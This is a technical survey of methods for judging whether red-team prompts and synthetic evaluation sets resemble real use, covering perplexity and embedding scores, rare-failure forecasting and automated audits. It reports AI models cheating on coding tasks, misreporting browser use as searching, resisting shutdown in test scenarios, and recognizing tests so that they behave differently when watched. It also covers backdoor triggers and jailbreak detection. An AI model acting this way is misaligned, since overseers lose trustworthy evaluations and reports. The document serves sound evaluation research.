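Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether an effect carries over to another context. On the task with Mary and John, they chose an attention head that helps the model avoid the repeated name and a later head that copies the other name. They measured the effect of replacing the later head's output, first with the earlier head unchanged and then with it altered. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so patching one head at a time gave nearly the right answer for this pair. They regard this result as exploratory, partly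 because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

Choosing similar prompts also limits the mismatch. On the same task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.919 between the two kinds of patch when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompts were less similar. It was 0.996 for prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In all these experiments the patched activations came from natural runs, so a score at the intervention site would have done little to reveal the mismatch.

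## Checking whether red-team inputs resemble real use

A prompt produces all of a model's activations together, so a red-team input, unlike steering, can't put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. But people may never write that input in real use, and how much that matters depends on what the red team wants to show.

### Possible, exploitable and likely failures

The weakest claim a red-team result can support is that a failure is possible. One transcript proves this, even if the prompt is gibberish. A stronger claim is that an adversary could cause the failure. Because adversaries choose their own inputs, this claim depends on whether an attacker could find such a prompt and get it past the product's safeguards, not on whether ordinary people write prompts like it. A realism score adds little support to either claim.

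Checking whether a red-team input resembles real use helps show whether ordinary users will encounter the failure it triggers. Suppose one prompt triggers a failure 90% of the time, but only one conversation in a billion contains anything like it. Another type of request triggers a failure 1% of the time and appears in one conversation in a thousand. Over a billion conversations, we should expect about one failure from the first and 10,000 from the second, although the first looks far more alarming in a red-team report.

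Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that optimizing prompts can turn up behaviors "too rare to ever come up in practice". Anthropic similarly advises that a failure found in its own audits should change estimates of deployment risk only if a similar setup could plausibly arise and the model would behave the same way outside the audit. Some tests aren't meant to be realistic, so a realism score is irrelevant to them. For this reason, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) leaves out test instructions that ask for prompts as weird as possible.

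The user's message is only part of what the model receives. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that trigger unintended behavior in several models. Failure rates fell greatly, though not to zero, when the search included the system prompts (standing instructions that precede every conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Testing ordinary questions without the system prompt can therefore overstate how often the product fails, and an out-of-distribution score computed from the question alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

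### Three ways to score a prompt

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula for a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $\Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been drawn from ten equally likely ones.

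Perplexity averaged over a long prompt can miss a short strange passage. If 480 ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and 20 garbled ones have a probability of 0.00001 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 14, compared with 10 without the garbled part. The perplexity of the garbled tokens alone is 100,000. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a windowed perplexity that averages over short stretches to catch such passages. In its tests, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text.

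Low perplexity doesn't make a prompt typical. *ContextBench* (2025) points out that cross-entropy, a closely related measure, favors generic sentences and repeated words and depends on which language model does the scoring.

A nearest-neighbor score on text embeddings compares prompts by meaning instead. A separate model, trained to give similar texts similar vectors, turns each prompt into a single vector, and the score is the distance to the $k$-th closest real prompt. It can detect a fluent request about something users never ask about. It may miss a few garbled tokens attached to an ordinary request, because they hardly change the overall meaning. The results in *Trust The Typical* also suggest that accuracy may be modest, since every embedding distance misclassified most of one class at the 95% threshold.

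The third option is to measure distance between the tested model's own activations, at a chosen layer and token position. This captures distinctions encoded in the model, possibly including signs of a test that a general-purpose embedding leaves out. But each model needs its own reference set and threshold, so scores for different models aren't directly comparable. Topic confounds both kinds of distance. Few real conversations concern nerve agents, so a red-team question about them will look unusual even if it is worded exactly like a real user's. Comparing it with real users' questions about dangerous chemicals would show whether it looks unusual because of its subject or because the prompt is artificial.

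All three scores can fail to flag fluent text about an implausible situation. One scenario in *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing method, casts the model as an intelligence agent called "Agent-Alpha", which reads an intercepted order to purge its weights and replace it with "Agent-Beta". Every sentence is good English, so the perplexity would probably be low. If the reference set contains spy stories and role-play, the scenario may also have close neighbors there. It is unrealistic because nobody runs an intelligence service this way, and recognizing that takes knowledge of the world.

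### False alarms on genuine users

A realism check is of little use if it rejects many prompts from real users. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) set a perplexity threshold that flagged 1% of 735 real user prompts from OASST1, a public collection. Failure-causing prompts from a random method were trivial to detect, but a third of those from a method that produced more natural text passed. These were short English requests with invented product names, a wrong term or a sentence cut off partway, mistakes that real users also make.

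One percent of 735 is only about seven prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 2%. Even when the overall rate is acceptable, the rate for a small group can be much higher, as in the earlier example of a rarer language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* predicts this problem for code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity, and questions whether one threshold can suit every topic. The same concern applies to odd formatting. A red team should therefore report separate false-alarm rates for users who write in less common languages, paste in code or format their prompts oddly.

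A language model can also judge realism directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, but also 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations. Most of these false alarms came from users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Such a judge can therefore label a student's exam question unrealistic, even though students are ordinary users.

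Some real conversations are unusual but especially important for safety. Stanford's DelusionEval replays parts of real users' delusional conversations to newer models. These models all showed less delusional and sycophantic behavior than the original transcripts, but still showed some of the problems it tests for. A filter calibrated on typical chats might flag many of these conversations as out-of-distribution, and removing them would hide failures that real users have already experienced.

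### Searches that favor realistic prompts

Instead of scoring prompts after a search, a red team can build realism into the search. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats finding prompts as a problem of inference, which by Bayes' rule means

$$P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{behavior}) \propto P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{prompt})$$

A prompt that triggers the behavior 9% of the time is more useful to find than one that triggers it 90% of the time if people are a hundred times more likely to write the first. But when a language model estimates $P(\text{prompt})$, the probability that someone would write the prompt, the search has the same weaknesses as perplexity as a measure of realism.

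Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed a method in 2025 for a different difficulty. If a model misbehaves once in a million responses to a prompt, a hundred samples will almost certainly contain no failure, and the search can't tell whether a revised prompt is any better. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that Transluce samples from a separate proposal model and uses the result to compute a lower bound on the tested model's propensity, called the propensity bound or PRBO. A bound of this kind follows from Jensen's inequality:

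$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[s(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x) + \log s(y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $p$ the tested model, $q$ the proposal model, and $s(y)$ a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the response shows the behavior. Suppose the proposal model always writes the same harmful response, with a score of 1, and the tested model gives that response a probability of one in a million. The failure rate is then at least one in a million, and it may be much higher because the model could fail with many other responses. If a change to the prompt raises the probability to one in 100,000, the bound rises tenfold, so it can guide the search long before ordinary sampling turns up a failure.

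According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The agents found previously unknown behaviors, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. But the bound applies to the response once the prompt is given. Schwettmann says these methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world. Measuring that would require real user data or realistic simulations of users.

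A later Transluce project, *WeirdChat*, has the same limitation. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, all in response to single prompts. One model made a sexual advance to a user who asked about grout cleaner. Another answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. By sampling many responses, they estimated that some behaviors appear 1% of the time and others consistently. These rates measure how often a model misbehaves on the prompts they found, not how often people write those prompts.

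The catalog would be a good test for nearest-neighbor scores because its prompts resemble different kinds of use. The grout question should have close neighbors in any large sample of chats. The lifeboat question has bullet points and markup tags, so it looks more like input from an application built on the model. If the reference set contains only chats, the lifeboat question might score as out-of-distribution because of its format.

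In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of queries, instead of individual prompts, that lead a model to violate a stated principle. A category might be queries in Chinese that ask about family roles. They trained one model to propose categories and another to write queries that fit them, using public data such as WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. A third model scores how badly each response violates the principle, and a fourth scores how explicitly the query asks for bad behavior, so that the search favors violations the query didn't explicitly ask for.

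They tested seven models against 12 principles. Their two search methods consistently found worse categories than randomly sampling natural ones did. For one model, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A category is more practical than a single prompt because researchers can count how many real conversations match it. If one in 50,000 conversations matches, and the model fails on 20% of those, users will see about four failures per million conversations.

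Other searches set minimum scores for realism. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for ordinary instructions that lead computer-operating agents to cause harm, and requires scores of at least 85 for realism and 80 for plausibility in context. A plausibility judge might catch an "Agent-Alpha" story that a perplexity check would miss. However, runs on operating-system tasks averaged 9.8 rounds of quality refinement, and a passing score is weaker evidence of realism after such optimization than it would be for a first draft.

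*BLOOM-WILT* applies its realism constraint to the model's response. It makes responses that show the behavior more likely, but excludes tokens to which the unmodified model assigns too low a probability. With Qwen3.5-4B and encouragement of self-harm, the average rating for the behavior rose from 51% to 100%, while the typical probability of a token under the unmodified model rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. The responses are therefore fairly natural token by token, but they may still be rare. If ten decisive tokens each had a probability of 5%, that exact sequence of choices would occur about once in ten trillion attempts. The prompts come from scenarios that the paper describes as sometimes contrived.

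### Estimating rare failures at deployment scale

A model that passes a test of a thousand prompts may still fail regularly when it answers a billion. Jones and colleagues predict such failures from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the behavior. If $p_i$ is this probability for query $i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

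With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is 63%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the worst queries a deployment will contain. Among the highest elicitation probabilities, $-\log p$ tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries start at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

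They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A language model instructed to write such requests produced both the test queries and the "deployment" queries. The forecast's accuracy therefore applies to real users only if the test queries resemble theirs, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study how the two differ. A developer could check this with a nearest-neighbor score. If a threshold flags 5% of fresh user queries but 40% of the test queries, the forecast describes a different population from the one the developer cares about.

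Williams and colleagues avoid most of the problem by starting from real conversations. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. They applied this method to models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared the predicted failure rates with the rates after release. Across 60 combinations of model and failure type, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They also compared the method with evaluations built from deliberately difficult prompts, which covered only some types of failure. In the 13 cases across these releases where both made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

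The simulation had a smaller advantage over the simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Realistic prompts were not enough to make the test realistic, because most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

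Outside researchers don't have these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the procedure with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and predicted real failure rates to within roughly a factor of three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to tool use and long-running tasks, which are rare in WildChat. WildChat probably has the same gap as a reference set for scoring prompts, so it would suit ordinary chats much better than work by AI agents.

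Other methods reduce the number of samples needed but don't specify which prompts to use. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests by blending its output probabilities with those of a less safe version of it. Compliance is common when the blend is close to the less safe version, and the method extends the trend back to the original model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 30% of those reach the target, the probability is 0.3%. They generate prompts by converting random vectors to tokens, and they state that their results are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

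### The objection from rare triggers

Filtering red-team prompts by realism could hide rare failures. A backdoor, for example, may respond only to a string that nobody would type by accident, chosen so that ordinary testing won't reveal it. That string will probably lie far from every natural prompt, and a red team that discards unrealistic prompts would then miss the backdoor.

This is a sound argument against filtering. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will, so the finding supports a claim about exploitation whatever the input's out-of-distribution score. Even for accidental failures, the absence of natural neighbors doesn't rule out similar prompts in real use. If none of a million sampled real conversations resembles a prompt, the true rate of similar conversations could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. If the model fails in 90% of those,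 that allows up to 2,700 failures per billion conversations.

Rare triggers may also not have high scores. The technology questions that Rahn and colleagues found use a language, format and topic that are each common, and only the combination is unusual. Whether a filter rejects them depends on how well the embedding represents such combinations.

The better use of the score is to keep every finding and estimate how much it contributes to ordinary risk. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses a technique called importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for having done so:

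$$P_{\text{natural}}(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{search}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{natural}}(x)}{p_{\text{search}}(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

$F(x)$ is 1 if prompt $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise. A prompt that the search produces a thousand times more often than users do gets a weight of one thousandth. The formula works only if the search has some chance of producing every natural prompt that fails.

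Calculating these weights directly from nearest-neighbor distances would be a mistake, because the density estimate depends on the distance raised to a power that grows with the number of dimensions. If natural prompts vary in 50 directions, a 10% error in the distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 117.

Sampling real conversations by group is more reliable. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for failures too rare for their method, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. A developer could use the score to find the most unusual 1% of conversations and test them more heavily. Suppose the model fails on one in 10,000 of these and one in ten million of the rest, for an overall rate of 1.1 per million. A random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.11 failures on average. If half the sample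 came from the unusual group, that half would contain about five failures. Dividing five by 50,000 and multiplying by the group's 1% share gives an estimate of one per million, close to the true rate.

This helps only if failures are concentrated among unusual conversations. For failures like the sexual advance after a question about grout, taking half the sample from the unusual group would mostly waste tests. A sample of past traffic also can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger has never been used. Developers have to search for such a trigger deliberately, and they should report how far the input they find is from real prompts, how often the model fails when the trigger is present, and who could plausibly supply it. They can then give a planted trigger high priority because of what an attacker could do with it, while estimating that almost no ordinary user will ever set it off.

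## Checking synthetic evaluation data

A set of generated prompts must cover what people ask about, in roughly the right proportions, to show how often a model fails in real use. Scoring prompts one at a time can't check coverage or proportions.

### One hundred paraphrases

Suppose a developer has 1,000 real prompts, picks one about a router that keeps losing its connection, and has a language model paraphrase it 100 times. The paraphrases all lie close to the original, so they get nearly the same nearest-neighbor score. If the original passes comfortably, so do they, and their conformal p-values look ordinary, even though the test set contains only one request. A model that handles router problems well but gets medication doses badly wrong would get a perfect result on this test set.

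Image generators can fail in the same way. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) studied StyleGAN, a face-image generator with a setting that trades variety for quality. When the setting strongly favored quality, the faces were good but looked much alike. The Fréchet distance, which combines quality and variety in one number, gave about the same score to a version with varied but nearly all distorted faces and a version with good but less varied ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore measured quality and variety separately.

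### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be the vectors of the real prompts and $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ those of the generated ones. Each vector has a neighborhood, a ball that extends to its $k$-th closest neighbor in its own set. Its radius is $r_k$. Precision is the share of generated prompts that fall inside some real prompt's neighborhood, and recall is the reverse:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert Y_j - X_i\rVert \le r_k(X_i)\ \text{for some } i\big]$$

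$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert X_i - Y_j\rVert \le r_k(Y_j)\ \text{for some } j\big]$$

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added two measures that use only the real prompts' neighborhoods:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert Y_j - X_i\rVert \le r_k(X_i)\big]$$

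$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert Y_j - X_i\rVert \le r_k(X_i)\ \text{for some } j\big]$$

The table shows what the four measures would give for the router prompts with $k=5$, if the original has a typical number of close neighbors.

| Measure | Failure it detects | 100 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Generated prompts unlike any real one | 100% |
| Density | The same, with less credit for being near isolated real prompts | about 1.1 |
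| Recall | Real prompts that the generator couldn't have produced | 0.1% at most |
| Coverage | Real prompts with no generated prompt nearby | about 0.6% |

Precision and density find nothing wrong, while recall and coverage are close to zero.

Naeem and colleagues introduced density and coverage because a few outliers can distort precision and recall. If one of the 100 paraphrases were gibberish, its fifth-closest generated neighbor would be a router prompt far away. Its neighborhood would include every real prompt closer to it than that neighbor, which could be half of the real prompts. Recall would then jump from 0.1% to about 50%, but coverage would not change. A real outlier with a huge neighborhood can similarly distort precision. Density reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the radii of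 the neighborhoods.

Density and coverage also have known expected values. If the generated prompts came from the same distribution as the real ones, density would average 1 and coverage would average

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

whatever the distribution or the number of dimensions. With 10,000 prompts in each set and $k=5$, this is 96.9%. With 100 generated prompts and 1,000 real ones it is only 38%, so 38% is the right standard for judging the paraphrases' 0.6%.

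A generated set can still score well on coverage when its proportions are wrong. If half of real prompts are about writing and half about coding, but only 30% of the generated ones are about writing, expected coverage with 10,000 prompts in each set falls only from 96.9% to 94.6%. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found that coverage can also miss changes in variety. In simulated data, it stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated examples increased substantially. The paper also reports that density was unreliable with 10,000 examples or fewer. Density's average is exactly 1 at any sample size, so the unreliability probably comes from large random variation.

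### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. For the nearest-neighbor version, which *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) sets out step by step, a researcher pools the real and generated prompts, finds the $k$ nearest neighbors of each prompt $Z_i$ in the pool, and computes the share that come from the same set as the prompt itself:

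$$T = \frac{1}{k(N+M)}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the } r\text{-th neighbor of } Z_i \text{ is from the same set as } Z_i\big]$$

If two equal-sized sets come from the same distribution, they mix thoroughly and $T$ is close to 50%. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and counts how often the shuffled $T$ is at least as high. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the neighbors, so the researcher only has to find them once. With the 100 paraphrases and 100 real prompts, one of which is the original, $T$ would be about 98%.

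This result would show that the sets differ, but not whether the generated prompts are unrealistic or merely repetitive. The test can also miss an extreme difference. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates, each natural activation is closer to the center than to any other natural activation. If all the generated vectors sat near the center, every vector, real or generated, would have a generated vector as its nearest neighbor, so $T$ would be 50%, the same as for two identical sets.

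Counting each set separately reveals the problem, since 100% of the generated vectors' neighbors come from the generated set and 0% of the real vectors' neighbors come from the real set. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (2026) analyzes these two counts, and *ASK-NN* (2026), a test for drift in text, uses only the count for the reference set. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a version of the test that draws subsamples because the ordinary test performs poorly when one set is much larger, as with a million real chats and 300 test scenarios.

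Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier instead:

1. Label equal numbers of real and generated examples.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two kinds apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on $n$ test examples averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 400 examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. In the example with too few writing prompts, a classifier using only the topic would reach 60%, so this test detects the wrong proportions, which barely affected coverage.

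The examples that the classifier labels most confidently also show where the sets differ. But *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that setting data aside for testing leaves less for training, which hurts when the sets are small. When the sets are large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 test examples, 52% accuracy is four standard deviations above chance, and the cause could be a stray space at the end of every generated prompt. The accuracy is therefore more useful than the p-value, and it helps to remove trivial formatting differences first.

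### Generated users and real ones

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison with real conversations. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators, most of them ordinary language models, play a user with the same goal. Another model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. Mehri and colleagues embedded the descriptions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, grouped them into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

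The main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the proportions match exactly. Between real users with similar goals, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Between real and simulated users, it ranged from 0.246, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, to 0.660. A linear classifier told real from simulated users with 90.92% to 99.63% accuracy. Gemini's simulated coders rarely wrote the terse, bossy messages that real coders write, and they thanked the assistant too much. Mixing Gemini's conversations with GPT-5.4's lowered the coding divergence only slightly, to 0.226.

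When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users. The topics matched because the simulators had real users' goals, and ordinary embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. Most of these conversations would probably pass a nearest-neighbor check on the same embeddings. A low score is weak evidence of realism when the generator started from real material.

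Simple statistics, such as the number and length of turns, can reveal differences between real and simulated conversations that don't show up in embeddings. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat conversations averaged 4.31 turns and 113 words per turn. Three kinds of prompted simulator averaged between 6.45 and 8.62 turns, with 68 to 88 words per turn. Constraining the length brought one of them down to 4.45 turns, but its turns were still shorter than the real ones, at 92 words.

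### Models that recognize tests

Even a set that passed all these checks could contain cues that let a model recognize it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, whose EvalDetectBench builds on that work, Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and obtained AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents.

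EvalDetectBench uses 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1, which underestimated some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. Among the closed models, the newest in each family recognized tests best. Results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure performance, yet it usually said that the transcript came from a test, so a task can look useful and still be recognizable as a benchmark item.

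Li and colleagues also found that differences in which model wrote the assistant's side accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. All the judges rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The same bias could affect nearest-neighbor scores. If the reference conversations come from one model and the test transcripts from another, part of the distance will reflect the assistant's style. Scoring only the user's messages would avoid most of this bias.

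Models seldom mention that they suspect a test. Heidari and colleagues used a linear classifier on the activations of each model they studied to separate 200 WildChat prompts from 200 evaluation prompts, but the models gave no sign of awareness in more than 93.9% of responses. The classifier may have relied partly on topic or format, so its success doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also reports that models represent tests and real use separately, and suggests that they can readily identify current deception tests as artificial.

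How often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test varies with the model and its training. Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement learning run in which the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

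### Realism filters in automated audits

Several attempts to make tests harder to recognize use Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model simulates the user and the results of the target model's tool calls. Petri began at Anthropic, and Meridian Labs now develops it as *Inspect Petri* in collaboration with UK AISI. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if one seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenario instructions to add specific names and background and to make the opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

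On Claude models, the classifier reduced expressed test awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic used expressed awareness to guide the changes, so a drop in it was likely, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet about how much unspoken awareness fell. Misbehavior rates stayed broadly similar for most models. Several models took less initiative, probably because they missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look safer simply because the model doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

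Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment. They rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, inside Petri and ran ordinary tasks from their institute's own Claude Code logs through the simulation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. An accuracy well below 50% would still mean that a model could tell the transcripts apart but had the labels backward. The models recognized the simulation much more reliably when it contained opportunities to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were so high.

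Souly and colleagues argue that some suspicion of this kind may be unavoidable, since models rarely do such work in real life. They add that the same tasks would probably provoke the same suspicion in deployment, in which case the test would still be informative.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge model compared each audit with a real Claude Code transcript, and the researchers measured how often it picked the audit as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. With these materials, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% across five scenarios that tempted the audited model to cheat on a coding task. In a scenario about preventing a shutdown, the rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario,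 which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%.

### Evaluations built from production traffic

Williams and colleagues had a new model continue real ChatGPT conversations, which avoids the need for invented users. Their detector labeled 5.12% of these continuations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about how someone might oversee or grade it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of continuations, and 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests.

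These figures come from the most favorable case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. When Li and colleagues tried the method across model families, replacing up to nine of the last messages, the model that wrote the original conversation still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Developers normally start with conversations from an earlier model in the same family, a case that probably falls between these two.

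AI agents are harder to simulate because the results of their tool calls depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the model had no extra help, a judge picked the simulation as real 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance.

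### Does distance predict recognition?

None of these studies measured both distance to real data and test recognition for the same prompts, but indirect evidence suggests that the two are only loosely related. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the more realistic of two real transcripts, and it consistently chose ordinary coding sessions over harmful WildChat conversations. A broad reference set would contain conversations similar to the WildChat ones, since they come from real use, but the model still judged them less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so two models can judge the same input differently even though its text-embedding distance is the same.

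The effect of recognizing a test on a model's behavior is just as uncertain. The more realistic coding audits by Kissane and colleagues did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, and an older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more. But with about 50 audits per condition, a change of ten percentage points would have been easy to miss. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. Steering models against test awareness has sometimes increased misbehavior, but that evidence has the problems described earlier.

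Researchers could test directly whether distance predicts if a model will recognize a test scenario. They would collect several thousand test scenarios and as many fresh real conversations, matched for topic, length and stakes. They would measure each item's distance to a separate reference set, using both text embeddings and the tested model's own activations, and ask the model in a separate session whether the item was a test. They would then compare items with the same topic and stakes, because otherwise a correlation might only mean that dangerous subjects are both rare and suspicious.

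The researchers should also test two edits to the items. Replacing a company's name with an obviously invented one adds a clue but hardly changes the distance. Translating the item into a less common language changes the distance substantially without adding a clue. If the first edit raised recognition and the second didn't, distance would be a poor substitute for measuring recognition directly. Finally, the researchers would run the model on both versions of each scenario and compare its behavior. Detecting a rise in misbehavior from 10% to 15% with 80% power takes about 685 independent runs of each version, far more than in the coding audits.

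### Private conversations and rare scenarios

The best reference data are private. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside applications, and conversations with attached files. Because of these gaps, an ordinary question about an attached contract could score as unnatural. WildChat is public but dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

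A developer could let outsiders submit test sets and return only the scores, but the scores can also reveal private information. With $k=1$, a distance of zero confirms that someone wrote exactly the submitted text. Returning only coverage or classifier accuracy for a large set reveals much less. Storing activations instead of text offers little protection, since the algorithm that Mishra and colleagues tested can recover prompts from natural activations.

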